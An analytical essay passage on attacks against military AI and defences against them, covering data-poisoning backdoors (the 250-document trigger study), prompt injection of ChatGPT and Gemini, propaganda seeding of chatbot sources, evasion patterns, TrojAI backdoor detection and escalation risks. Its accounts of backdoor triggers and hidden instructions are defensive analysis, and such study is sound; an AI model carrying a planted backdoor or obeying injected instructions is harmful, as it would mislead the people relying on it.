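Poisoning avoids many of these physical obstacles because text doesn't fade with distance or look different from the side. The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from a joint study that the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic published in October 2025. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed a small number of poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger, based on the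 computer command "sudo", followed by gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. With only 100 documents, the backdoor did not form reliably. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very expensive to poison.

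The number of poisoned documents needed is constant probably because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding millions of ordinary documents neither reinforces nor corrects what the model has learned about it. If an attacker wanted a model to give a false location for a well-known air base, the number needed would probably grow with the number of clean documents that give the true one, and there would be thousands of those. Broad damage also requires many poisoned documents. ExecutiveGov cites research in which poisoning 3 per cent of a training set reduced accuracy by 11 per cent, and 3 per cent of a billion documents is 30 million.

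Gibberish is also a modest effect. An enemy would mainly use it to make a model useless on a chosen subject. If the trigger were the name of a Taiwanese port, for example, a staff officer who asked about the port would receive nonsense. But the officer would notice immediately, as would anyone who had tested the model with a question about that port. ExecutiveGov's statement that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence, which stops at 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are probably many times larger.

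The researchers trained these models for the experiment, so this was still a laboratory test. Researchers have come closer to real conditions with prompt injection. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which they used hidden instructions to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, both widely used products. ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account, and another attack showed that an intruder could take over a smart home. Of the five kinds of attack, prompt injection therefore has the strongest evidence of working against systems in public use. The Pentagon's portal offers versions of both products, but an attacker could do less damage there if those versions cannot reach outside accounts or send messages.

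### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, one of Hershkovitz's cases of poisoning, is a more hostile example and was not an experiment. Its websites and social media accounts republish huge quantities of pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect that their operators are targeting the programs that collect text for chatbots. Under the definition of data poisoning used here, this would count as an attack whether the material entered a model's training data or the web pages it searches.

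Tests have found the network's material in chatbots' answers, but in different amounts. According to ExecutiveGov, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. A few months later Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for a Harvard journal on misinformation. Only about 5 per cent of the answers repeated false claims, and about 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful.

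Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims the network was pushing, and some of its questions took a false claim for granted or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it. Those questions test how a chatbot behaves when a user leads it towards a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the network had not corrupted the models. They found that chatbots cited its sites mainly on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, where a search turned up little else.

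That explanation is only partly reassuring for an intelligence service, because its analysts would mostly need a chatbot for obscure subjects, such as a particular bridge, a little-known militia or a village that changed hands the day before. A search on these subjects might find only a few dozen false pages. The Pravda network probably shows how an enemy could mislead such an analyst without controlling a model's training. None of the tests shows that the network has misled an armed force, and newer chatbots may handle the same questions differently.

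### What combat has shown

Deception is common in the war in Ukraine, but most of it was not aimed at a machine-learning model. Ukrainian workshops have built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia has fired cruise missiles at them, but the copies deceived people watching drone video. Both sides also jam each other's drones on a vast scale, but jamming attacks the radio link. In a combat case of evasion or poisoning, one side would have to be using a machine-learning model, the other would have to exploit how that model had learned, and a failure would have to result.

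In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres spread across the wings of parked Russian bombers, a fairly close example of an attack outside the laboratory. Some observers took the tyres for improvised protection against explosions. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them differently, saying that many image-recognition models struggle to identify an aircraft with tyres on its wings. If Moore was right, Russian crews had carried out an evasion attack without any calculation or knowledge of a particular model, using a common object that rarely appears on aircraft in training pictures.

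Only the first two conditions might hold in this case. Some long-range missiles compare their camera's view with stored pictures of the target, and the tyres might confuse them even if they use no machine learning. There is also no good public evidence that the tyres made a weapon miss. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit several of these bombers, some with tyres on their wings, but people were steering the drones by video with software as a backup, so the raid did not show whether the tyres confuse automated targeting.

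Opportunities for real attacks on models are growing, partly because of jamming. Bastian's presentation describes drones that are given AI so that they can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the pilot. An enemy has no model to fool when a drone depends on its pilot, but painted patterns and misleading shapes become worth trying once the drone can choose a target by itself, as the Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 reportedly did.

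### Why silence proves little

A successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet, since an enemy who learned of the method could retrain the model. The victim may never discover the interference, or may keep it secret to avoid revealing a weakness to other enemies or alarming allies. Failures also stay hidden, because an army that spent a year on patterned netting and found it useless has no reason to tell its rivals.

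SABER is meant to solve this problem, but it will also add to it. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, the programme as a whole is classified at the Secret level, and researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish. The American government may soon know much more about which attacks work, while outsiders see only what DARPA chooses to release. Published results could overstate or understate the threat, since an agency seeking money might publicise alarming ones, while commanders who want soldiers to trust their equipment might prefer to withhold them.

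The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks on models don't regularly succeed in combat, as a rough calculation shows. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that they do and that they don't. If they do, secrecy might still give a 70 per cent chance that no well-documented case is public yet. If they don't, the chance might be 95 per cent, allowing for the occasional false report. The absence of cases would then lower the estimated probability that attacks regularly succeed from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible allowance for secrecy leads to a similarly small change.

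The lack of public cases is stronger evidence about attacks that would be visible. Soldiers in Ukraine publish enormous amounts of drone footage, and both armies quickly copy whatever keeps people alive, such as metal cages on tanks and nets over roads. If a printed pattern reliably hid lorries from drones, thousands of lorries would probably carry it, and it would appear often in the footage. The likeliest reasons that such patterns aren't common are that they work poorly in the field and that human pilots, whom they would not fool, still steer most drones. The second reason will weaken as more drones choose their own targets. Poisoned training data would not appear in any video, so the lack of public cases is almost no evidence about whether someone has already tried it.

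## Whether defences can hold

If armies could protect their models cheaply and reliably, it would matter much less whether attacks work in the field. Rivals would gain little by planning them, and allies would have less reason to worry. Some defences are meant to make the model harder to fool. Others change the rest of the system so that when the model is wrong, as it sometimes will be, the error does little damage.

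### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the right answer for each altered input. Instead of parameters θ that keep the loss small on the original examples, they look for ones that keep it small after an attacker has done their worst:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ]

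The part in brackets is an evasion attack, which developers have to run on every training example. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. To save computing, *Generalist++* (2025) used only three steps in an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Defended models are also worse at their ordinary work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, published between 2018 and 2024, with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labelled 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The best undefended model labelled 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, so the defended one made about thirteen times as many mistakes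 on them. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 grey levels, 30 defended models averaged 73 per cent on unaltered pictures and 47 per cent under attack. Undefended models of the same designs did about 8.5 percentage points better on unaltered pictures.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, which is nearly true when the attacker has a copy of the model. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy attacks more than about 7 per cent of the pictures. In peacetime the share attacked is presumably near zero. But an enemy would choose the pictures that matter most, and if a mistake on one of those does ten times as much harm as a mistake on any other, the threshold drops below 1 per cent.

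Bigger models still need adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across 36 vision models, making a model ten times larger reduced the success of attacks by 13.4 per cent on average, while ten times more data reduced it by only 3.2 per cent. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that an undefended model that answers questions about pictures averaged a score of 1.0 on four standard tests after an attacker made tiny changes to the images. More adversarial training helped a great deal.

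The main weakness of adversarial training is that a model mostly learns to resist the attacks it was trained on. Training on faint changes to every pixel prepares it poorly for a painted panel that completely changes a few hundred pixels.

### What a certificate guarantees

Stronger attackers have broken many defences that at first seemed to work, so some researchers look for mathematical guarantees instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for what is now a standard method. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. A small change by an attacker gets lost in the much larger noise, and a formula gives the size of change that the vote is certain to withstand:

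R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level, p is the probability that the model gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival answer. R measures the total change to the picture, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness.

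With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.64 / √150,528, or about 0.0016, which is less than half a grey level.

A painted pattern is a far larger change. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that alters each of its 7,500 values by 0.5 has size 0.5 × √7,500, or 43, nearly 70 times the guaranteed radius. To guarantee a radius of 43 with the same agreement among the votes, the defender would need a noise level of about 34 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would leave nothing of the picture. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the model labels a clean picture of an ambulance as a lorry, the certificate only guarantees that small changes won't alter that label.

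In 2019 Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, and each certificate took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12 per cent of the time. An attacker can cause more refusals by pushing the vote towards a tie, and when a drone is trying to identify a tank, a refusal is almost as harmful as a wrong label.

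Results have improved a good deal since then. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues use an image generator to clean each noisy copy before passing it to the model. They certified 74 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 64 per cent at 1.0 and 29 per cent at 3.0. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the first figure could be off by about nine points either way. In 2026 researchers mostly reduced the computing time that certificates need. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than those using image generators, though the best image-generator methods still certify more pictures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports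 32.7 per cent at a radius of 1.5, compared with 56 per cent for Hedayatnia and colleagues.

Even a radius of 3.0 is far smaller than a patch of size 43. If the limit is instead on how much the attacker can change any one value, as in the evasion attacks described earlier, the guarantees are inherently small for theoretical reasons, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

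### Guarantees against patches

A separate kind of certificate for patches holds however strongly the attacker changes the pixels, as long as the changed area is small. The defender covers part of the picture with a black square large enough to hide the patch, then repeats this in different places until one of the squares must have hidden it. The best-known version, PatchCleanser, also tries the squares in pairs. If the model gives the right answer under every pair, no patch that fits inside one square can change the system's answer.

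*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser, used with a normally trained model, certified only 4.8 per cent of German road signs against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. A square big enough to hide a patch could also hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the model on signs with squares over them raised the figure to 60 per cent. A tank detector could run into the same difficulty, because a square over the turret may leave something that looks like a bulldozer.

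The gain against actual attacks was smaller than the jump in certificates suggests. When Saxena and colleagues added digital attack patches to the images, their retrained model was right 80.7 per cent of the time without the black squares and 85.7 per cent with them.

This protection takes a lot of computation. With 36 positions for the square there are 666 combinations to check, so a drone that certified every frame of video at 30 frames a second would have to run its model almost 20,000 times a second. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking pairs by placing single squares so that several of them cover each possible patch, and improves on PatchCleanser by up to 13.4 percentage points. Larger patches remain a problem for all of these methods, and a soldier who can paint a whole lorry roof is not limited to small ones. *MRCert* (2026) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet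 of 44.2 per cent for patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8 per cent at 32 pixels. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), two earlier methods certified nothing once the patch was 96 pixels wide, nearly a fifth of the picture.

### What DARPA's GARD produced

DARPA launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to explain why models are vulnerable and to produce defences that worked against broad classes of attack. At the launch, DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

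DARPA's *GARD* lists four results: a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, training materials, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. These are useful for testing defences, but the summary doesn't give a figure for how much harder any model became to fool. In March 2024 an official said DARPA had handed new defensive capabilities from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD's tests were also limited, since in the seventh evaluation the organisers pasted patches digitally into simulated scenes, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains. A year after the handover DARPA launched SABER to attack real vehicles, so it evidently didn't think GARD had settled whether defences can hold.

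Later work on patches shows how much a defence's success can depend on the test. *PAD* (2024) describes software that finds patches and blacks them out without having seen the attack before. On the APRICOT dataset, it cut the attacks' success rate to 2.27 per cent. But on high-resolution driving images, the software often missed the patch and sometimes blacked out buildings instead, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). In physical tests described in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), it mistook people for patches and blacked them out, though the detector was meant to find people.

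### Searching for backdoors

None of these methods helps much if somebody has planted a backdoor. In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Its teams received trained models, some clean and some with backdoors, and had to tell them apart without seeing how they were trained. An army that downloads or buys a model is in the same position.

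*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two approaches that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but these oddities become fainter as models grow, and it works best when the defender has similar models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

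Detectors that do well on one set of backdoored models can do much worse when the backdoors change. In a test round on language models, four teams' detectors ranked every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the same kind of change barely hurt the detectors.

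Even an unreliable backdoor is a realistic threat to an army. If a painted trigger makes a detector miss a vehicle only 40 per cent of the time, a brigade that paints it on 50 lorries can expect to hide 20 of them in any one picture.

Clean models also cause false alarms. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may behave as though someone had planted a trigger, and Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural Trojans. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, of which ten have backdoors, with a detector that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag about 58 models, and only about 15 per cent of those will have a backdoor. Investigators will have to examine the flagged models by hand or throw them away.

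Even after finding a backdoor, TrojAI's teams could only weaken it. They couldn't be certain of having removed it completely without damaging the model. The programme also left out models with more than 7 billion parameters, which almost certainly include the commercial models on the Pentagon's portal. Hershkovitz's view that detection is weak therefore still looks right, at least for the largest models.

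### Control of data sources

Keeping poisoned data out is usually cheaper than finding its effects later. The security agencies recommend hashes, signatures and logs, which cost very little compared with training a model. These work best when an army collects its own data, such as footage from its own drones.

Few armies train a model entirely on their own data. If an army starts with a public model trained on 14 million pictures from the web and adds 50,000 of its own, its records cover less than half of one per cent of the training data. Reese and colleagues think it impractical for any single organisation to vet such outside material fully. Even careful data records don't show whether an attacker has altered the model's parameters directly or hidden a backdoor in the design of the network. An employee with legitimate access can do either. Records therefore have to cover models as well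 as data, including who has handled each file.

Records also speed up recovery. If an agency discovers that one supplier's labels were false, it can look up which models were trained on them and retrain those. Without records, it has to distrust all its models. Hershkovitz considers the realistic goal to be that an agency knows where its data came from, how far to trust it, and what to do when that trust proves misplaced.

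### Several independent sensors

Lohn judged in 2020 that defenders were losing to attackers at the level of the model, and that robustness was most likely to come from the wider system. For example, a self-driving car whose camera misreads a stop sign may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic. An attacker has to fool both sensors or find a point where the system depends on only one.

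How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a pattern hides a tank from a drone's ordinary camera 60 per cent of the time and, independently, from its thermal camera 20 per cent of the time. If the drone reports a tank when either camera detects one, the tank escapes only when both miss it, or 12 per cent of the time. If the drone reports a tank only when both cameras detect one, the tank escapes 68 per cent of the time, more often than with the ordinary camera alone.

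If a drone reports a tank whenever either camera sees one, a decoy has to fool only one camera. Requiring both cameras to agree makes decoys less effective, but then camouflage has to fool only one. An enemy who works out which setting a drone uses will choose decoys or camouflage accordingly. A commander could have drones report anything that either camera sees, but require both to agree before they fire.

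The 12 per cent figure also depends on the two failures being unrelated. But smoke can blind several sensors at once, and the PLA's multi-signature decoys are built to fool several. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, which matters far more on a cheap drone built to crash into its target than on a large surveillance aircraft.

### Working without the AI

The last resort is to do the job without the model. This defence works against every kind of attack on the model, including ones nobody has thought of, but it is slower. If a targeting staff handles 500 possible targets a day with AI and 50 by hand, the fallback is useful only if commanders have decided beforehand which 50 come first.

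Staff also have to know when to switch away from the AI, and a fooled detector gives them no warning. An army could check by flying its drones over its own vehicles every morning and counting how many the software finds. This would reveal a general decline in detection within a day, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears only on enemy vehicles. Hershkovitz advises planners to assume that some poisoning will succeed, and to run exercises in which the AI's output is plausible but wrong. These are probably more valuable than exercises in which the system shuts down, because people find it easier to replace a tool that has stopped working than to doubt one that seems to work.

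### Whether attackers have the advantage

Attacks take far less money and computing than defences. Lohn's triceratops attack ran on a free cloud computer, and poisoning an image collection could cost as little as $60. Defences take eleven times the training, or hundreds of model runs for each picture, and give only partial protection. But defenders can develop a defence once and copy it to every drone they own, and the figures for attacks leave out the work of reaching a particular enemy's model.

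It also matters who can change their methods last. In published research this is usually the attacker, because the defender releases a model and others then look for ways to break it. In war it depends on the attack. An army that prints a pattern on 3,000 camouflage nets can't easily change it, while its enemy can retrain a detector on a few captured nets and send the update to its drones within days. Prompt injection favours the attacker, who can rewrite a web page in a minute and try again. With a backdoor, the attacker acts first and the defender has years to look for it, but TrojAI's results suggest the defender may still not find it.

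The comparison changes again when the aim is to protect a mission instead of a model. Suppose drones make ten passes over an area to find one convoy, and a pattern has an 80 per cent chance of fooling the detector on any one pass. If the failures are independent, the drones have an 89 per cent chance of finding the convoy. If they all run the same model, and the pattern fools it either on every pass or on none, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

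Better training that cut the pattern's success from 80 to 60 per cent would raise the lower figure only to 40 per cent. Using different models and sensors, so that they don't all fail together, could help much more. But armies like to standardise because one system is cheaper to maintain and easier to teach. Even separately trained models also share many mistakes.

Some missions can't tolerate even one wrong output. An air-defence crew with 15 seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner has no time for a second look or a return to manual methods. RAND Europe's suggestion that attacks on AI favour the attacker is most convincing for missions like this, and least convincing for slow work such as mapping supply depots, where analysts can look again later. An army has some control over which situation it faces, because it decides how much time and how many independent checks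 to leave between a model's output and an irreversible action.

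## Whether interference with AI could widen a conflict

In a hypothetical crisis, two countries are massing troops along a shared border when the software one of them uses to track aircraft begins to lose contacts across 80 kilometres of the front. Its engineers need two days to find out whether the cause is unusual weather or tampering. The generals point out that an enemy would want to blind them just before attacking. The government can wait, put its forces on alert, or strike the sites it suspects. If it orders an alert, the other country, which may have done nothing, sees crews arming aircraft for no visible reason and orders its own alert.

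*AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how unreliable models could lead to malfunctions, and malfunctions to miscalculation and escalation between states. Interference with AI, or the mere suspicion of it, could widen a conflict in the same way. Whether attacks on AI should be called "strategic" depends mainly on whether they could widen a conflict.

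When a military AI system fails, its owner may not know whether somebody attacked it. If the failure harms another state, for instance by directing fire at its ship, that state may not know whether the owner intended the harm.

### The same failure in peace and in a crisis

RAND Europe found that faults are hard to tell from attacks, which matters most when a government already fears war. Suppose the software behind several sensors fails in the same week, and that the probability of such a cluster of failures is 0.8 in a week with an attack and 0.1 in a week without one.

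In peacetime a government might expect an attack in one week out of 100. Over 1,000 weeks, 10 would contain an attack, and 8 of those would produce a cluster. The other 990 would produce 99 clusters by accident. So only 8 of the 107 clusters, about 7 per cent, would come from an attack.

In a crisis the same government might put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 weeks, the 300 with an attack would produce 240 clusters and the other 700 would produce 70, so about 77 per cent of the clusters would come from an attack. If a is the probability that the government gave to an attack beforehand, the general rule is:

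probability of an attack after a cluster = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.1(1 − a))

As with the misidentified aircraft in the earlier example, the evidence is the same in both cases and only the government's starting estimate differs.

The 77 per cent is probably too high, though, because it is based on how often models fail by accident in peacetime. A crisis brings more flights, more jamming, tired operators and vehicles the model has never seen. If these raised the chance of an accidental cluster from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of an attack would fall to about 46 per cent. Staff who left out this correction would think an attack more than three times as likely as a fault, when the two were about equally likely.

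An attack may also have come from someone other than the main suspect. If there is a one in four chance that the attacker was a third country or a criminal group, the 77 per cent probability of an attack becomes a 58 per cent probability that the main suspect attacked.

Whether a government should retaliate for a suspected attack on its military AI depends on how sure it is of the attacker and how much harm a mistake would do. Let D be the harm from leaving a real attack unanswered, and W the harm from retaliating against a country that did nothing. Retaliation looks better only when the probability that the suspect did it is above W / (W + D). If W is nine times as large as D, the government needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, and it should keep investigating until it is. If it fears that waiting will leave it unable to fight, D may grow as large as W, and the threshold falls to 50 per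 cent. The risk of mistaken retaliation is therefore greatest when a country both expects an attack and doubts that its forces would survive one.

Calling the suspected government hardly helps if it only denies the attack, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both do so. The call is more useful if the suspect offers something that a guilty government would be reluctant to give, such as pulling its aircraft back from the border. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes preparing for such moments with an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officers who had already explained several harmless failures to each other might find the next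 explanation easier to believe.

### The Chinese cargo ship

The American plan to board a Chinese ship is the closest recent case. CNN reported it on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, and the other published accounts draw on that report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the fullest summary. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

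The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. It was formatted like any other report, and commanders treated it as routine intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that CNN did not say what the cargo was or where the ship was going. But Homeland Security Newswire names Iran as the destination. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a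 Chinese Ship* is more restrained, saying a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

An older case supports the milder forecast. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded near the Gulf for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, which Washington refused, and Chinese officials resented the affair for years, but the two sides never came close to fighting. However, that intelligence error, made without a chatbot, happened in peacetime, while the 2026 boarding would have taken place during a war in which American forces were already fighting.

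Nobody appears to have suspected an attack in the 2026 case. But if somebody had planted a false page about the ship among the public sources the chatbot read, it could have written the same report, and officials who learned that "the AI got it wrong" would have had little reason to look further. An army used to such mistakes may therefore overlook a real attack. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, so American staff may already be close to that point.

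If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington could have truthfully explained that a chatbot had misread a manifest. But Beijing would have had difficulty judging whether that was true, because a government that wanted to search a Chinese ship for some other reason could have given the same explanation.

### False alarms in the Cold War

Military warning systems have made dangerous errors without any attacker interfering. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Cold War early-warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and these errors could have led to retaliation if people had not noticed them.

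Two of these alarms show how people recognised that they were false. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

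Petrov's decision shows that people in a tense government do not always read a fault as an attack. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, and relations with Washington were as bad as they had been for years. But the evidence looked wrong for a real attack, and this outweighed the tension. In the terms of the calculation above, an American attack was very unlikely to appear as exactly five missiles, so the report was evidence of a fault.

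AI could weaken both of these safeguards. Officers in 1979 could compare the screens with separate sensors, but sensor fusion combines sources into a single picture, and a commander may no longer be able to see them separately. A deliberate attacker, unlike sunlight on clouds, can also study what a real attack looks like and imitate it. The 1979 alarm was convincing at first because someone had designed the training scenario to be realistic.

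### What wargames have found

Historical cases are few, and participants remember them selectively. Wargames let researchers present the same crisis to many groups and change one fact at a time.

The largest relevant war game dealt with cyber weaknesses in nuclear command, the nearest substitute for a game about attacks on AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analysed the decisions of 580 players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. They played in 115 teams of three to five, each advising the leader of a fictional country through two moves of a crisis. The researchers varied what teams knew about weaknesses in their own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and about exploits that would work against the other side's.

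Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to test whether doubt about technology leads players to strike first or hold back, and whether confidence in a technical advantage leads them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of their own weaknesses gave players no immediate reason for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The greater danger came from players who had an exploit and trusted it too much, because they planned more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. Over time, weaknesses also encouraged teams to hand launch authority to lower commanders or automate it, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

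Most teams were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, 38 of 115 teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used a nuclear weapon. In the second, 79 of 97 teams ordered an alert and nine used a nuclear weapon.

These results count against the idea that a frightened victim would lash out, but they lend some support to a different worry about counter-AI. A general staff that believes it can switch off the enemy's models may start a campaign it would otherwise have thought too risky. The game could not show two governments frightening each other because, according to the archive record *International Crisis Stability War Game*, it had no opposing team and no referee to decide what each move achieved.

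In another game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), experts played advisers to the US president in a crisis with China and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crews had a lot of training or little. Whatever the teams recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia, a force of fishing boats that the Chinese military directs. The researchers also had language models play the game to compare their behaviour with that of the experts.

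The study is a good test of how a government behaves after its own AI has killed foreigners, but not of how the foreigners would behave. No team had to wonder whether China had made the weapon misfire. The study also acknowledges that its participants were disproportionately American.

Payne (2026) looked at the victim's side in simulated nuclear crises between AI models, discussed in the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The model whose action had changed knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action, as Beijing would have with the boarding.

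In the post's main result, accidents led to all-out nuclear war twice as often as the models' own choices did. The program always made an accident more severe than the intended move, which makes this result less alarming. Language models are also not a reliable guide to how presidents would act. The human teams in Schneider and colleagues' game mostly avoided nuclear weapons, even when ordered to manage a war.

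### The Baltic workshop and the argument from effects

Kunertova's study for NATO contains the best-developed case against the worry that interfering with AI could escalate a conflict. Participants in its Washington workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones, in numbers meant to overwhelm air defences, and discussed seven possible responses.

The participants generally put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones, first, and often together. Conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons (lasers and powerful microwaves) came next. They thought economic sanctions would be useful only in the medium term. They thought NATO was least likely to use a nuclear weapon designed to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a wide area. They considered it the most escalatory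 option and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

Kunertova describes this as a ranking by escalatory potential, but the order also reflects participants' preferences and how quickly each measure would work. Sanctions are surely less escalatory than air strikes, but came later in the order because they are slow.

The workshop concluded that AI is not escalatory in itself. Governments would react to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not software had steered the drones. Participants thought enemy troops close to the border were more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. Kunertova calls this an effects-based logic. In a means-based logic, the type of weapon matters regardless of the harm it does. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of means-based logic, which is why the pulse weapon came last although it might kill few people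 directly.

Kunertova cites a wargame study by Erik Lin-Greenberg which found that attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. *Attacking Big Data*, written by two legal scholars for West Point's Lieber Institute, considers it unlikely that data poisoning would amount to a use of force under the UN Charter. If that is right, a state that discovers a poisoned model can protest, impose sanctions or retaliate in cyberspace, but the poisoning alone does not give it the right to respond with military force.

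The argument is strong where the effects are plain. No government will go to war because an evasion attack made a detector miss one lorry. But in the Baltic scenario everyone knew that drones were attacking and roughly who had sent them. AI was the weapon, and nobody was interfering with NATO's own models. An attack on an air-defence model may have no effect on the ground until the aircraft arrive. For a few hours before that, the government's only evidence is that the screens are wrong, and it loses the time in which it could have responded.

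The attacker may not control the effects. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a state that poisons an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system may instead cause economic losses or harm civilians. An opponent that judges attacks by their effects would respond to the harm to civilians, even if the attacker intended much less.

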